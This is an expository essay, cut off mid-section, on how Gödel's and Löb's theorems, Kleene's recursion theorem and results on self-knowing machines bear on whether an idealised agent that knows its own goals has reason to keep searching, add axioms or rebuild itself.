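# Unprovable truths and self-knowledge: whether a rational agent can accept its own limits

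## The question and the theorems behind it

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, are results in mathematical logic about how much a fixed set of axioms can prove. Over the next 25 years, Alfred Tarski, Alan Turing and Martin Löb proved closely related theorems. Gödel's theorems apply to any consistent reasoner that can do basic arithmetic and works from axioms a program could list. Such a reasoner cannot prove some truths of arithmetic, nor can it prove that its own axioms are free of contradiction.

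Most philosophical writing on these theorems concerns the foundations of mathematics or the dispute over whether a human mind could be a machine. The theorems also raise a question about rational agency. Suppose an agent understands them and knows exactly what its own goals are. Could it accept its limits as a fact about its situation and plan around them, or would something still push it to keep searching, extend its axioms or rebuild itself?

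In a small example, an agent's one written goal is to go through a list of equations and record whether each has a solution in whole numbers, entering nothing without a proof. The equations are Diophantine, meaning they contain only addition, multiplication and whole-number coefficients. (x² + y² = 2 has whole-number solutions, and x² + y² = 3 has none.) The agent reasons from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. It eventually reaches an equation, E, that has no solution, but this can't be proved in Peano arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the existence of such equations follows from work Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970.

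The agent can substitute numbers into E forever without finding a solution, and it can search through proofs forever without finding one that settles whether a solution exists. It might leave the line blank and turn to the next equation, keep searching in the background, adopt stronger axioms, or write a successor that reasons differently. Which of these is sensible depends on what the theorems rule out, which is less than people often suppose.

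### Theory, proof and truth

A theory T is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a program can check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier sentences in the list. "T proves φ" means that the sentence φ has a proof in T. Since checking is mechanical, a program can also list everything T proves, though nobody can say in advance how long a particular theorem will take to appear.

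Peano arithmetic has a few axioms for zero, for the successor operation (which takes each number to the next), and for addition and multiplication. It also has induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for every property the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but a program can check whether any given sentence is one of them.

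A sentence of arithmetic is true when the natural numbers are as it describes, whether or not anyone can prove it. T is *sound* when everything it proves is true, and *consistent* when it never proves a contradiction, meaning both a sentence and its negation. A sound theory is always consistent, because a contradiction is never true, but a consistent theory can still prove false sentences. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, by elementary logic, so it is useless as a guide to what is true.

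A sentence is *undecidable in T* when T proves neither it nor its negation. Undecidability is therefore relative to a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a common misunderstanding that Gödel found truths nobody can prove at all. Any sentence undecidable in T can be proved in some other theory, trivially in one that takes the sentence as an axiom. The interesting question is whether anyone would have good reason to believe that axiom.

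The example contains a case of this. If E had a solution, the agent could prove it by substituting the solution and doing the arithmetic. So anyone who learns that Peano arithmetic leaves E undecided also learns that E has no solution. But they learn this from outside the theory, so the agent still can't record the answer, because its rule forbids entries without a proof.

The limits do not apply to all reasoning. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete set of axioms, and Tarski proved the same for Euclidean geometry. An agent that reasoned only about Euclidean geometry would not face incompleteness. Incompleteness arises when a theory has both addition and multiplication of natural numbers, because these are enough to express statements about the theory's own proofs.

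### The diagonal lemma and Gödel's two theorems

Gödel assigned numbers to symbols, and then to strings of symbols. Zach describes the original scheme in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme I’*. The sign for zero gets 1 and the successor sign gets 3. A string whose signs have the codes a, b, c… gets the number 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ, and so on through the primes, so "the successor of zero" is 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Under such a coding, "x is a proof of y" becomes a relation between numbers that is as mechanical to check as "x divides y", and the language of arithmetic can express it. The formula □φ abbreviates "some number codes a proof of φ in T".

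Everything else here depends on an asymmetry between proving that a sentence has a proof and proving that it has none. If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, since it can verify the particular proof. But if T does not prove φ, it is not guaranteed to prove ¬□φ ("φ has no proof"), because that is a claim about infinitely many candidate proofs.

The *diagonal lemma* states that for any property A of numbers that the language can express, there is a sentence D such that T proves that D holds if and only if the code number of D has property A. *Diagonalising* a formula with one blank means putting the formula's own code number into the blank. Let B be the formula "the result of diagonalising __ has property A", and let D be the result of diagonalising B. D then attributes property A to the result of diagonalising B, which is D itself. The lemma gives only an equivalence between D and a statement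 about a number, which is all the proofs need, although people often describe D as a sentence that talks about itself.

For the first incompleteness theorem, let the property be "has no proof in T". The lemma then yields a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose T proved G. Then T could check the proof and so prove □G, but it would also prove ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. Suppose instead that T proved ¬G. Then it would prove □G, which says that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, no number does, so T would have proved a false existence claim, which it can do without contradicting itself. So T does not prove G if it is consistent, and it does not prove ¬G if it also proves no false existence claims of this kind. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that T neither proves nor disproves as long as T is consistent.

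If T is consistent, G is unprovable in T, and therefore true, since G is equivalent to its own unprovability. Adding G to T as an axiom gives a larger theory with its own Gödel sentence, and so does every further enlargement, as long as a program can still list the axioms.

The second theorem follows because the argument just given is elementary enough to carry out in T. Con(T) is the arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is some fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1. By formalising the first half of the argument, T proves "if Con(T), then G has no proof", which is to say Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, but T cannot prove G if it is consistent. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. John von Neumann, who had heard Gödel announce the first theorem at Königsberg in September 1930, worked out the second for himself and wrote to Gödel about it in November,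 but Gödel had already sent off a paper that contained it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007), von Neumann told Gödel that classical mathematics now had no rigorous justification.

That seems too strong. A proof of Con(T) inside T would have been poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. Other theories can also prove T's consistency. In 1936, for example, Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent using a stronger form of induction. This approach has a real but familiar limitation, since it won't satisfy someone who doubts the stronger principle more than the weaker one.

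Rosser's trick gives a version of the consistency claim that T can prove despite the theorem, but this version is too weak to reassure an agent about its own consistency. The trick is to count φ as "properly provable" only if φ has a proof and no proof of its negation comes earlier in the numbering. T can easily prove that 0 = 1 is not properly provable, because there is a proof of 0 ≠ 1 at some definite place in the list and only the finitely many candidates before that need checking. But a sceptic worries about contradictions anywhere in the list, and the reworded claim does not rule out those that come later.

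The second theorem also gives an example of a consistent theory that is not sound. If we add to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the new theory is still consistent, since otherwise Peano arithmetic would prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. But the new theory proves the false statement that it is inconsistent.

### Turing and Tarski

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, proved a related limit. David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical method that would decide, for any formula of elementary logic, whether it is provable (the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem). Turing showed that no such method exists, and Alonzo Church did so independently in the same year. Turing's argument concerned what he called "circle-free" machines, which go on printing digits for ever, but textbooks now usually give a version about halting.

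No program can take the text of any program and any input, and always determine correctly whether that program eventually stops on that input. If such a program H existed, we could use it to build a program D that takes a program text p and runs H to check whether p stops when run on its own text. D would loop forever if H's output was yes, and stop if it was no. When run on its own text, D would therefore do the opposite of what H predicted, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

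Incompleteness follows. If some sound T settled every sentence of arithmetic, we could build H by listing T's theorems until either "it halts" or "it never halts" appeared for the program in question. The same reasoning applies to the agent and its equations more directly than Gödel's sentence does. No program can sort all sentences into those T proves and those it does not, so the agent has no general way to tell whether an unfinished search for a proof is slow or hopeless.

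Tarski's theorem is that T, if consistent, has no truth predicate for its own language. Such a predicate would be a formula True such that, for every sentence φ, T proves that True holds of φ's code number if and only if φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to "is not True" would then give a sentence L that T proves equivalent both to L's being True and to L's not being True, so T would be inconsistent. Zach recounts that Gödel first arrived at incompleteness through the undefinability of truth. Provability in arithmetic can be defined within arithmetic but truth cannot, so the two cannot coincide. If everything provable is true, some truths must therefore be unprovable.

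An agent that wants to vouch for its own reasoning would naturally say that T is sound, meaning that everything T proves is true. By Tarski's theorem, T's language cannot express this in a single sentence. The agent can only say it for one sentence φ at a time, in the form □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ). The remaining question is which of these instances T can prove.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether sentences equivalent to their own *provability* are provable. Löb answered in 1955 by proving, more generally, that if T proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then T already proves φ.

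His argument needs only three facts about provability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists as the Löb conditions:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 is the point about checking a given proof. D2 holds because one can join a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and add ψ as the last line. D3 is D1 carried out inside T, and verifying it for Peano arithmetic takes pages of drudgery. The derivation below follows the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

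1. S ↔ (□S → φ), for some sentence S, by the diagonal lemma.
2. S → (□S → φ), from 1.
3. □(S → (□S → φ)), from 2 by D1.
4. □S → □(□S → φ), from 3 by D2.
5. □S → (□□S → □φ), from 4 by D2.
6. □S → □□S, by D3.
7. □S → □φ, from 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the assumption.
9. □S → φ, from 7 and 8.
10. S, from 1 and 9.
11. □S, from 10 by D1.
12. φ, from 9 and 11.

The sentence S amounts to "if S is provable, then φ". The textbook compares the reasoning to an old trick for proving that Santa Claus exists, which starts from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". That trick is a paradox, but replacing truth with provability makes it a theorem, because the step from "provable" to "true" then requires the assumption at line 8.

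The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction, ⊥. Con(T) is ¬□⊥, which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. So if T proves Con(T), it proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥.

Löb's theorem is surprising because the claims it forbids are so modest. Let φ be "E has no solution", which Peano arithmetic does not prove. Then Peano arithmetic does not prove "if there is a proof that E has no solution, then E has no solution" either. An agent confined to that theory cannot give itself even this conditional assurance. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* explains how the assurance could fail. The axioms do not exclude structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers". In such a structure, □φ ("φ has a proof") may hold because one of these numbers codes a "proof" with infinitely many steps. We know that this is not a real proof, but the axioms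 alone don't rule it out.

*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, presents a puzzle based on reading too much into the theorem. The theorem seems to justify the formula (□φ → φ) → φ, which by ordinary logic implies ¬□φ → φ. Every unprovable sentence would then be true, including 2 = 1. The error is to confuse assuming □φ → φ with having proved it. Line 11 applies D1 to S, but D1 works only on sentences T has proved, and under a mere assumption S has only been derived from that assumption. An agent may therefore suppose that its reasoning is reliable and see what follows without reaching an absurdity. But if it is consistent, it cannot prove □φ → φ in T for every φ.

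### What could be left to want

The dispute about the agent and equation E concerns what this report will call *residual drive*, a working term that does not come from the literature. It means a preference for further search, new axioms or self-change that remains after the agent has taken account of all it can know about its goals and limits. "Preference" is used in the decision-theoretic sense of what the agent would choose, given the choice. The condition about limits excludes plain ignorance. If an agent looks for a proof in T because it has no idea whether one exists, that search is not residual drive, and when the agent should give up is a question about stopping rules.

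Whether the equation agent has a residual drive depends first on its goal. Suppose it loses nothing by leaving a line blank. Once it knows that its theory leaves E open, it has no reason to look further in that theory, and so far no reason to change theories. Now suppose its goal is to fill as many lines as possible, using any axioms it has good grounds to believe. Then it will keep looking for new axioms, because each new theory leaves new equations open. This fits the definition of a residual drive, but the goal explains it. The harder case is an agent whose goal doesn't reward the search. The drive would be inescapable only if something about being rational produced it whatever the agent's goal.

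Two similar conditions should be distinguished from it. The first is an unmet preference that no action could help satisfy. The agent may prefer a world in which Peano arithmetic settles E to the actual one. But nobody can change what follows from a given set of axioms, so the preference gives the agent no more reason to do anything than a wish that π were a fraction would. The agent can keep this preference forever and still be finished with the question, as far as its conduct shows.

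Frustration is the other concept close to residual drive, but either can occur without the other. A mathematician who has given up on a problem for good may still be miserable about it, but has no residual drive. A program with no feelings does have one if it spends half its running time on E until someone turns it off. An argument that an agent has one therefore needs further premises to show that it has the other. The two often occur together in people, which may be why it is tempting to infer one from the other.

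If rationality itself supplies such a drive, it could plausibly arise from four sources. The most obvious is the wish to know. Gödel doubted that there were problems human reason could never solve, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to a somewhat Kantian conviction that reason would be deeply irrational if it posed questions it could not answer. On that view, a question left unanswered counts as a failure of reason.

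Another source is what an agent commits to by reasoning. An agent who sincerely reasons from T presumably takes its axioms to be true, and therefore consistent, but T does not prove Con(T). In a 1951 lecture quoted in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, Gödel argued that a person who sees that a set of axioms is correct thereby has a mathematical insight that cannot be derived from those axioms. If the agent adds this insight as an axiom, the argument applies again to the enlarged theory, so accepting each theory might itself be what leads the agent to extend it.

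An agent also needs to trust its own reasoning. It relies on □φ → φ when it acts tomorrow on what it proved today, or when it builds a successor to reason in its place. Löb's theorem implies that the agent cannot prove this principle for every φ. Yudkowsky remarked in the *Cartoon Guide* that this might be a problem for self-modifying AI systems, and later writers call it the Löbian obstacle.

The last pressure is the need to predict one's own choice. An agent weighing its options may want to know which one it will take, but if it can react to the forecast, it is in the same position as Turing's program D, which does the opposite of whatever H predicts. The agent might need to change itself to become predictable, or it might find that it can deliberate well without the forecast. This pressure has little to do with an interest in mathematics, because an agent with no curiosity about E or any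 other equation still has to decide what to do next.

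## What it means for an agent to know its own goals and its own program

If an agent fully knows its own goals, that could mean that it has the exact text of its goals and of the program that pursues them. It could mean that the agent also knows everything the text implies, including what to do in every situation. Or it could mean that the agent knows its own knowledge to be true. An agent that reasons from axioms can have the text, but it can't, in general, know everything the text implies. It can know that its knowledge is true only if it doesn't know exactly which program it is.

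### Having the text

At first sight no program could contain its own complete text. A program that stored a copy of itself would also have to store the copy inside the copy, and so on without end. The way round this is to store part of the text and compute the rest. Programs that print their own text, known as quines, work like this. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe the two parts: some data that holds a template of the program, and instructions that fill the template with the data itself and print the result. In the programming language Python one line is enough:

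`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The part in quotation marks is the template, and %r marks its blank. The final command puts the template, quotation marks included, into its own blank and prints the result. The %% comes out as a single %, so the output matches the original line character for character. Diagonalising a formula uses the same trick.

Stephen Kleene published the general result in 1938. His second recursion theorem implies that if a program could do something when given its own text, some program can do the same without being given its text. More exactly, for any computable function f(p, x) of a program text p and an input x, there is a program z whose output on every input x is f(z, x).

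The proof is very short, as Moschovakis (2010) points out in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*. Let S(p, q) be program p with its first input fixed as q. Producing S(p, q) from p and q is a mechanical operation on texts. Let e be a program that takes two inputs, t and x, and computes f(S(t, t), x). Now let z be S(e, e). Running z on x means running e on e and x, which gives f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x). When students asked Kleene how he had found this, he replied that he had just "fiddled around" with S.

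A program can therefore do more with its text than print it. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates the first T steps of its own run, for any chosen T. They say the theorem would not apply without the limit T, but Moschovakis's version also covers functions that give no output for some inputs, so it would apply without the limit. The limit matters instead because a program that waits for a complete step-by-step simulation of itself never finishes, since its run would have to contain a simulation at least as long as the run.

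The theorem proves that self-knowing programs exist, but it doesn't show that any particular system is one. Zhang and colleagues reviewed experiments on large language models and found no evidence that current ones have complete access to a description of themselves. An ideal agent, however, can have the full text of its own program. If its goal is written into that program, as it is for the agent with the list of equations, the agent also has its goal word for word.

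### Knowing what the text implies

Suppose an agent has a button and the text of a program P. Its goal is to press the button if P eventually halts and to decline if P never halts. The goal is precise, and the agent knows it completely. But to know whether to press the button, the agent has to know whether P halts, and Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P.

The example works only if the agent must choose in finite time either to press the button or to decline. If it could wait indefinitely, it could run P, press the button if P halted, and otherwise keep waiting. It would then act correctly for every P, although if P ran forever, it would never learn that it had been right not to press.

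The difficulty arises even with very short programs. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a program of fewer than two dozen lines that searches for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and halts if it finds any. Pierre de Fermat asserted in 1637 that no such numbers exist, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. An agent with this program and a button would have understood its goal perfectly in 1637. Charlesworth also shows how to turn any conjecture into a halting question, by writing a program that searches for a proof of it from the standard axioms of set theory and halts on finding one. So for almost any mathematical statement, the correct use of the button can depend on whether that statement has a proof.

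For any single P, though, either the agent that always presses or the agent that always declines is correct. Turing's theorem shows that no one program chooses correctly for every P. An agent that acts only on what it can prove can fail even on a single P. If P searches for a solution to the equation E, then P never halts, but Peano arithmetic doesn't prove this. An agent that needs such a proof before it declines will therefore never decline.

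Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that many properties of programs are undecidable, as halting is. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is "eventually outputs a false equation." The theorem does not cover "has fewer than a hundred lines," because that concerns the text, or "presses the button within a thousand steps," because running the program for a thousand steps settles it.

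Kleene's theorem gives a quick proof. Suppose a program R decided some property of this kind. Then there is a program that obtains its own text and runs R on it. If R outputs that the program has the property, the program goes on to behave like one that lacks it, and if R outputs that it doesn't, the program behaves like one that has it. Either way, R is wrong about this program. No general method can work out what programs will do, because programs can have their own text. An agent may still know a great deal about its own behaviour case by case, just as anyone can tell what a program whose only command is to print "0" will do.

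It seems that an agent can know its goal even if it can't tell whether to press the button. A doctor who wants her patient to recover knows what she wants before she knows which drug will work. She lacks facts about the patient, though, whereas the button agent already has all the information that determines the answer. This difference matters for how the agent should handle its uncertainty, but it seems a poor reason to deny that the agent knows its goal. The agent lacks a fact about P, which it could not learn by reflecting further on what it wants. If knowing a goal required knowing such facts, almost nobody whose goals depended on arithmetic could know their own goals.

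### Knowing that one's knowledge is true

Philosophers call knowledge *factive* because nobody can know something false. An agent might be factive, in that everything it counts as known is true, without knowing this about itself. To make the difference precise, Alexander (2014), in *A machine that knows its own code*, uses a system known as epistemic arithmetic. Its language, due to Stewart Shapiro, adds one symbol to the language of Peano arithmetic: Kφ means that the agent knows φ. The axioms about knowledge are these:

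- E1: Kφ, whenever φ is logically valid.
- E2: K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).
- E3: Kφ → φ.
- E4: Kφ → KKφ.

The agent also knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic and E1 to E4. E3 expresses factivity. Knowing factivity is the stronger condition K(Kφ → φ).

An agent can consistently assume this for every φ, despite Löb's theorem, because the diagonal lemma applies to □φ, which is a statement about numbers, whereas K is so far just a symbol attached to sentences, with nothing connecting it to numbers. K becomes connected to numbers if the agent is a machine, meaning that some program e lists everything it knows, and the agent knows that e is that program. It can then replace "I know φ" with "φ is in the output of e", which is a statement of arithmetic.

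William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that an agent cannot know its program in this sense and also know that it is factive. The derivation below follows Alexander's streamlined version in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2018). Let D be a sentence that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "D is not in the output of e".

1. D ↔ D is not in the output of e, by the diagonal lemma.
2. KD ↔ D is in the output of e, because e is the agent's program.
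3. KD ↔ ¬D, from 1 and 2.
4. KD → D, by factivity.
5. D. If D were false, the agent would know D by 3, and then D would be true by 4.
6. KD. Line 5 follows by logic from 1, 2 and 4. The agent knows all three, so by E1 and E2 it knows D.
7. ¬D, from 3 and 6, which contradicts 5.

The argument holds through line 5. Anyone who knows from outside that the agent is factive and that its program is e can conclude that D is true and that the agent doesn't know it. The problem starts at line 6, which requires the agent to know line 4 as well as satisfy it. Alexander points out that Reinhardt's original result assumed knowledge of factivity without listing it as a separate condition, so the theorem was easy to misread as the false claim that no knowing machine can know its own program.

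Löb's theorem gives the same result. For an agent that knows its program, "φ is in the output of e" serves as □φ. If the agent also knew that its knowledge is factive, it would know □φ → φ for every φ, and so it would have to know every φ, including the false ones.

In 1967, Paul Benacerraf replied to J. R. Lucas's claim that Gödel's theorems show that minds are not machines. He argued that to outdo the machine I supposedly am by proving its Gödel sentence, I would have to know which machine that is. The theorems therefore leave open the possibility that I am a machine and can't find out which one. Aldini, Fano and Graziani, in *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, identify this possibility with a hypothesis that Reinhardt later stated formally but could not prove consistent.

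### What a machine can know instead

In 2000, Timothy Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture that a machine can know that everything it knows is true, and also know that it is some machine, without knowing which one. Reinhardt's impossible condition and Carlson's possible one differ in the order of two operators. The impossible condition has the form ∃e K(…), meaning that there is a particular program the agent knows to be its own. The possible condition has the form K∃e(…), meaning that the agent knows there is such a program. In the same way, someone can know that one of the tickets in a lottery will win without knowing which one.

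The proof is difficult because the obvious argument is circular. To show that such a machine is factive, one has to show that its axioms are true, and one of those axioms is that the machine is factive. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, explains how Carlson avoided this. Carlson replaced K with many versions of it, each labelled with an ordinal. The ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity, and any descending sequence of them ends. Each version of K covers only what follows from axioms with smaller labels, so one can establish truth stage by stage. He then showed that a proof with large labels can always be rewritten with smaller ones, so he could erase the labels at the end.

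Alexander found the opposite arrangement, a machine that knows its exact program and is factive but does not know that it is factive. The construction is easier and relies on Kleene's theorem. For each number n, there is a set of axioms that contains Peano arithmetic, E1, E2, E4, and the statement that program n lists exactly what the agent knows. The set also says that the agent knows all of these axioms, and it leaves out E3. For most n the statement about program n is false, because program n does something unrelated. But given n, one can mechanically write a program f(n) that lists all the consequences of the n-th set. By Kleene's theorem, some program n has the same output as program f(n). For that n, program n lists exactly what follows from the axioms, so the axiom about program n is true of the machine.

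The other axioms are easy to check, and whatever follows from true axioms is true, so the machine is factive. We can follow this argument, but the machine can't know that it is factive. It already knows its own program, so if it also knew this, the derivation above would apply to it.

Aldini and colleagues looked for an exception. They consider the statement "program e, run on its own number, outputs 1", where e is the program that outputs 1 for a number x exactly when the machine knows that program x outputs 1 on x. They show that the machine knows that if it knows this statement, then the statement is true. They conclude that a machine that knows which universal machine it is knows its own factivity. This conclusion is too strong, because the statement is a special case. It is true exactly when the machine knows it, so it is the kind of sentence Henkin asked about, and Löb's theorem implies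 that Alexander's machine already knows it. A machine that knows φ also knows "if I know φ, then φ", which follows trivially from φ. By Löb's theorem, a machine that knows its own program can know "if I know φ, then φ" only when it already knows φ.

### Machines that vouch for one another

A machine can know things about another machine that the other can't know about itself. In *Self-referential theories* Alexander arranges infinitely many machines in a well-founded order, meaning that every downward path ends after finitely many steps. He proves that such machines can all know one another's exact programs, and their own, while each knows that every machine below it is factive. He checks the machines from the bottom up, so when he reaches one whose axioms include the claim that the machines below it are factive, he has already established that claim. In a second family, each machine also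 knows that it is itself factive, but it knows the exact programs only of the machines below it. It knows only that it and the remaining machines each have some program.

These could also be successive versions of one agent. Version 1 could know version 0's exact program and know that version 0 was factive, version 2 could know the same about versions 0 and 1, and so on forever.

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019), one agent "totally endorses" another if it knows the other's program and knows that the other is truthful. No infinite sequence of agents exists in which each totally endorses the next. The proof uses programs that stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and a program that prints only programs standing for ordinals stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs. If agent A totally endorses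 agent B, A can write a program that prints every program B ever recognises as standing for an ordinal. Because A knows that B is truthful, A knows that the new program also stands for an ordinal. This ordinal is greater than any that B recognises. So each agent in the sequence recognises an ordinal larger than any the next one recognises, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end.

It follows that two machines can't totally endorse each other, since going back and forth between them would give an infinite sequence. A machine can't totally endorse itself either. This is Reinhardt's conflict again, reached without a sentence like D. The argument does require that the agents know some basic facts about ordinals. For machines that lack them, Alexander proved in the 2020 paper that some orders with infinite descents are possible, though his proof doesn't produce an example.

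He also offers the 2019 result as evidence against an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The evidence seems weak, because a designer may build a machine without knowing that it is truthful, and how far an agent reaches into the ordinals measures one special kind of mathematical knowledge.

### How much depends on the idealisations

No real agent satisfies E1 or E2. Knowing every valid sentence would mean knowing infinitely many, most of them too long to write down. Alexander defends the idealisation as a way to study the structure of knowledge without the arbitrary gaps in what any real agent happens to have thought of. The contradiction depends rather little on this idealisation. Its derivation uses a single instance of factivity and a few steps of elementary logic, so an agent that can follow seven lines of argument can reach it. An agent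 that never thinks the argument through avoids the contradiction, but only because it hasn't noticed what its claims about itself imply.

The assumption of unlimited memory matters more, because in these results "the agent knows φ" means that its program would eventually list φ, however long that took. A physical machine stops after some number of steps, N. For such a machine, the natural counterpart of D is a sentence equivalent to "program e does not list this sentence within N steps". If the machine is factive, the sentence is true and the machine does not list it within N steps. But a machine that kept running a little longer could check those steps, confirm the sentence and list it, so what is a permanent gap in the ideal agent's knowledge becomes a delay. Real agents also take in information while they run. In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, Alexander allows for this in passing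 when he notes that a program can list a machine's knowledge at least as long as nothing outside disturbs the machine.

Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem, published in 2006, extends much of the conflict to agents that sometimes make mistakes. Let A be an agent and S a piece of software, both of which may be fallible. If A can correctly deduce certain facts about how reliably S answers halting questions, then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's ability to settle them, because there is a halting question that A settles by a correct proof and S doesn't.

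The argument resembles Turing's, in which a program does the opposite of what H predicts. Suppose A can prove that S is right about halting whenever it gives an answer. A can then construct a program that does the opposite of S's answer about it, and that runs forever if S gives none. Any answer from S would be wrong, so S gives none and the program runs forever. A has now proved that the program runs forever, which S left open. If S were A itself, A would have settled a question that it doesn't settle, so no agent can correctly deduce these facts about itself. Charlesworth assumes that the formal system in which A's proofs count as correct is sound, which is much weaker than assuming that A never errs.

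The most questionable assumption is that a single operator, K, can cover the agent's knowledge of arithmetic, of its own program and of its own reliability, as if all three had the same source. An agent might instead learn its program by reading it off a disk and judge its reliability from its record. In the 1951 lecture, which Aldini and colleagues quote at length, Gödel allowed for such empirical knowledge. He argued that if some finite rule produced all the axioms we find evident, we could never know with mathematical certainty that all of them were correct, but we might know it "with empirical certainty", by induction from many instances.

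Suppose that e lists only what the agent can prove, and that the agent has good evidence, but no proof, that e is its program and that it is factive. It can follow the derivation to line 5 and conclude that D is probably true. It can't reach line 6, because it hasn't proved D. Its position is coherent, since an agent can have good evidence for a sentence it can't prove. It gives up certainty about its own reliability, which real agents rarely have.

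### What full knowledge of one's goals can mean

All of these conflicts concern the program that generates an agent's knowledge, which is usually much larger than the agent's goal. The goal "press the button if P halts, otherwise decline" contains no information about how the agent reasons. So an agent can know the exact wording of its goal and also know that the agent itself is factive, as long as it doesn't know its whole program. Alternatively, it can know its goal and its whole program, as Alexander's machine could, and be factive without knowing that it is.

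From here on, an agent *fully knows its own goals* if it has their exact wording, makes no mistake about that wording, and can work out whatever consequences its theory and time allow. It may also know its exact program. Full knowledge doesn't require knowing what the goals recommend in every possible case, or knowing both its exact program and its own factivity. No machine can have either kind of knowledge, so an agent doesn't need them before we ask whether it has a residual drive.

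An agent that knows its own program could not prove its own factivity by introspecting more. It could instead rebuild itself as a later machine in one of Alexander's orders, one that knows its earlier self to have been factive. The rebuilt agent would know more than the old one, but if it knew its new program exactly, it could not prove its own factivity either. These theorems give the agent no reason to rebuild itself. It would have one if its goals rewarded the extra knowledge, or if reasoning from a theory already committed it to trusting that theory.

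## Which truths are unprovable, and whether an agent can tell

The agent with the list of equations has a blank beside E. It can't tell from the blank alone whether it has yet to find a proof, whether it needs an axiom that it would accept if someone suggested it, or whether no reasoning could ever fill the blank. An agent can sometimes find out that its theory can't prove a sentence, but only by assuming that the theory is consistent, and no method works for every such sentence.

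### Five kinds of undecidable sentence

In November 1940, Gödel lectured at Brown University on the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap was in the audience and afterwards wrote down a question he had meant to ask. Do undecidable sentences like the one Gödel constructed in 1931 differ in kind from the continuum hypothesis, or only in how simple they are?

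Carnap's note is the starting point for van Atten and Kennedy, in *Gödel’s Modernism*. They consider sentences that are undecidable in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics. Every such sentence fits at least one of five descriptions:

1. Reflecting on the proof that the sentence is undecidable shows that it is true.
2. Reflecting on that proof does not settle the sentence.
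3. ZFC together with evident new axioms settles it.
4. No evident new axioms settle it, but human reason can.
5. No evident new axioms settle it, and human reason can't either.

The categories overlap. For example, if reflecting on a sentence's undecidability doesn't settle it, someone may still discover an evident axiom that does, which puts the sentence in both categories 2 and 3. The word "evident" rules out trivially adding the sentence itself as an axiom.

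Van Atten and Kennedy hold that category 4 is empty. A proof, in their sense, goes from evident axioms to its conclusion by evident steps. Anyone who has settled a sentence this way can write down the axioms and steps and add them to ZFC, and the extended theory will settle it too. The argument excludes oracles, which give correct answers without reasons, and axioms that people accept because they have useful consequences, since such support makes an answer only probable. So category 4 is empty partly because of what "settle" means here. An agent that accepted strong evidence in place of proof might fill in a line that no evident axiom settles, but the equation agent could not, because it needs proofs.

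The same classification works for weaker theories, with Peano arithmetic, for example, in place of ZFC.

### A Gödel sentence and Goodstein's theorem

In bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, the Gödel sentence is a claim about a program. Let M be a program that lists the theorems of the theory T and stops if it finds the sentence F, "M never stops". (M can refer to itself by Kleene's recursion theorem.) If M stopped, T would have proved F. But T can prove the outcome of any finished run, so T would also prove that M stops, making T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, M never stops, and F is true but unprovable in T.

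This puts F in category 1, because the argument that T can't prove F also shows that F is true, given that T is consistent. F is also in category 3 for anyone who finds T's consistency evident, since adding Con(T) as an axiom makes F provable.

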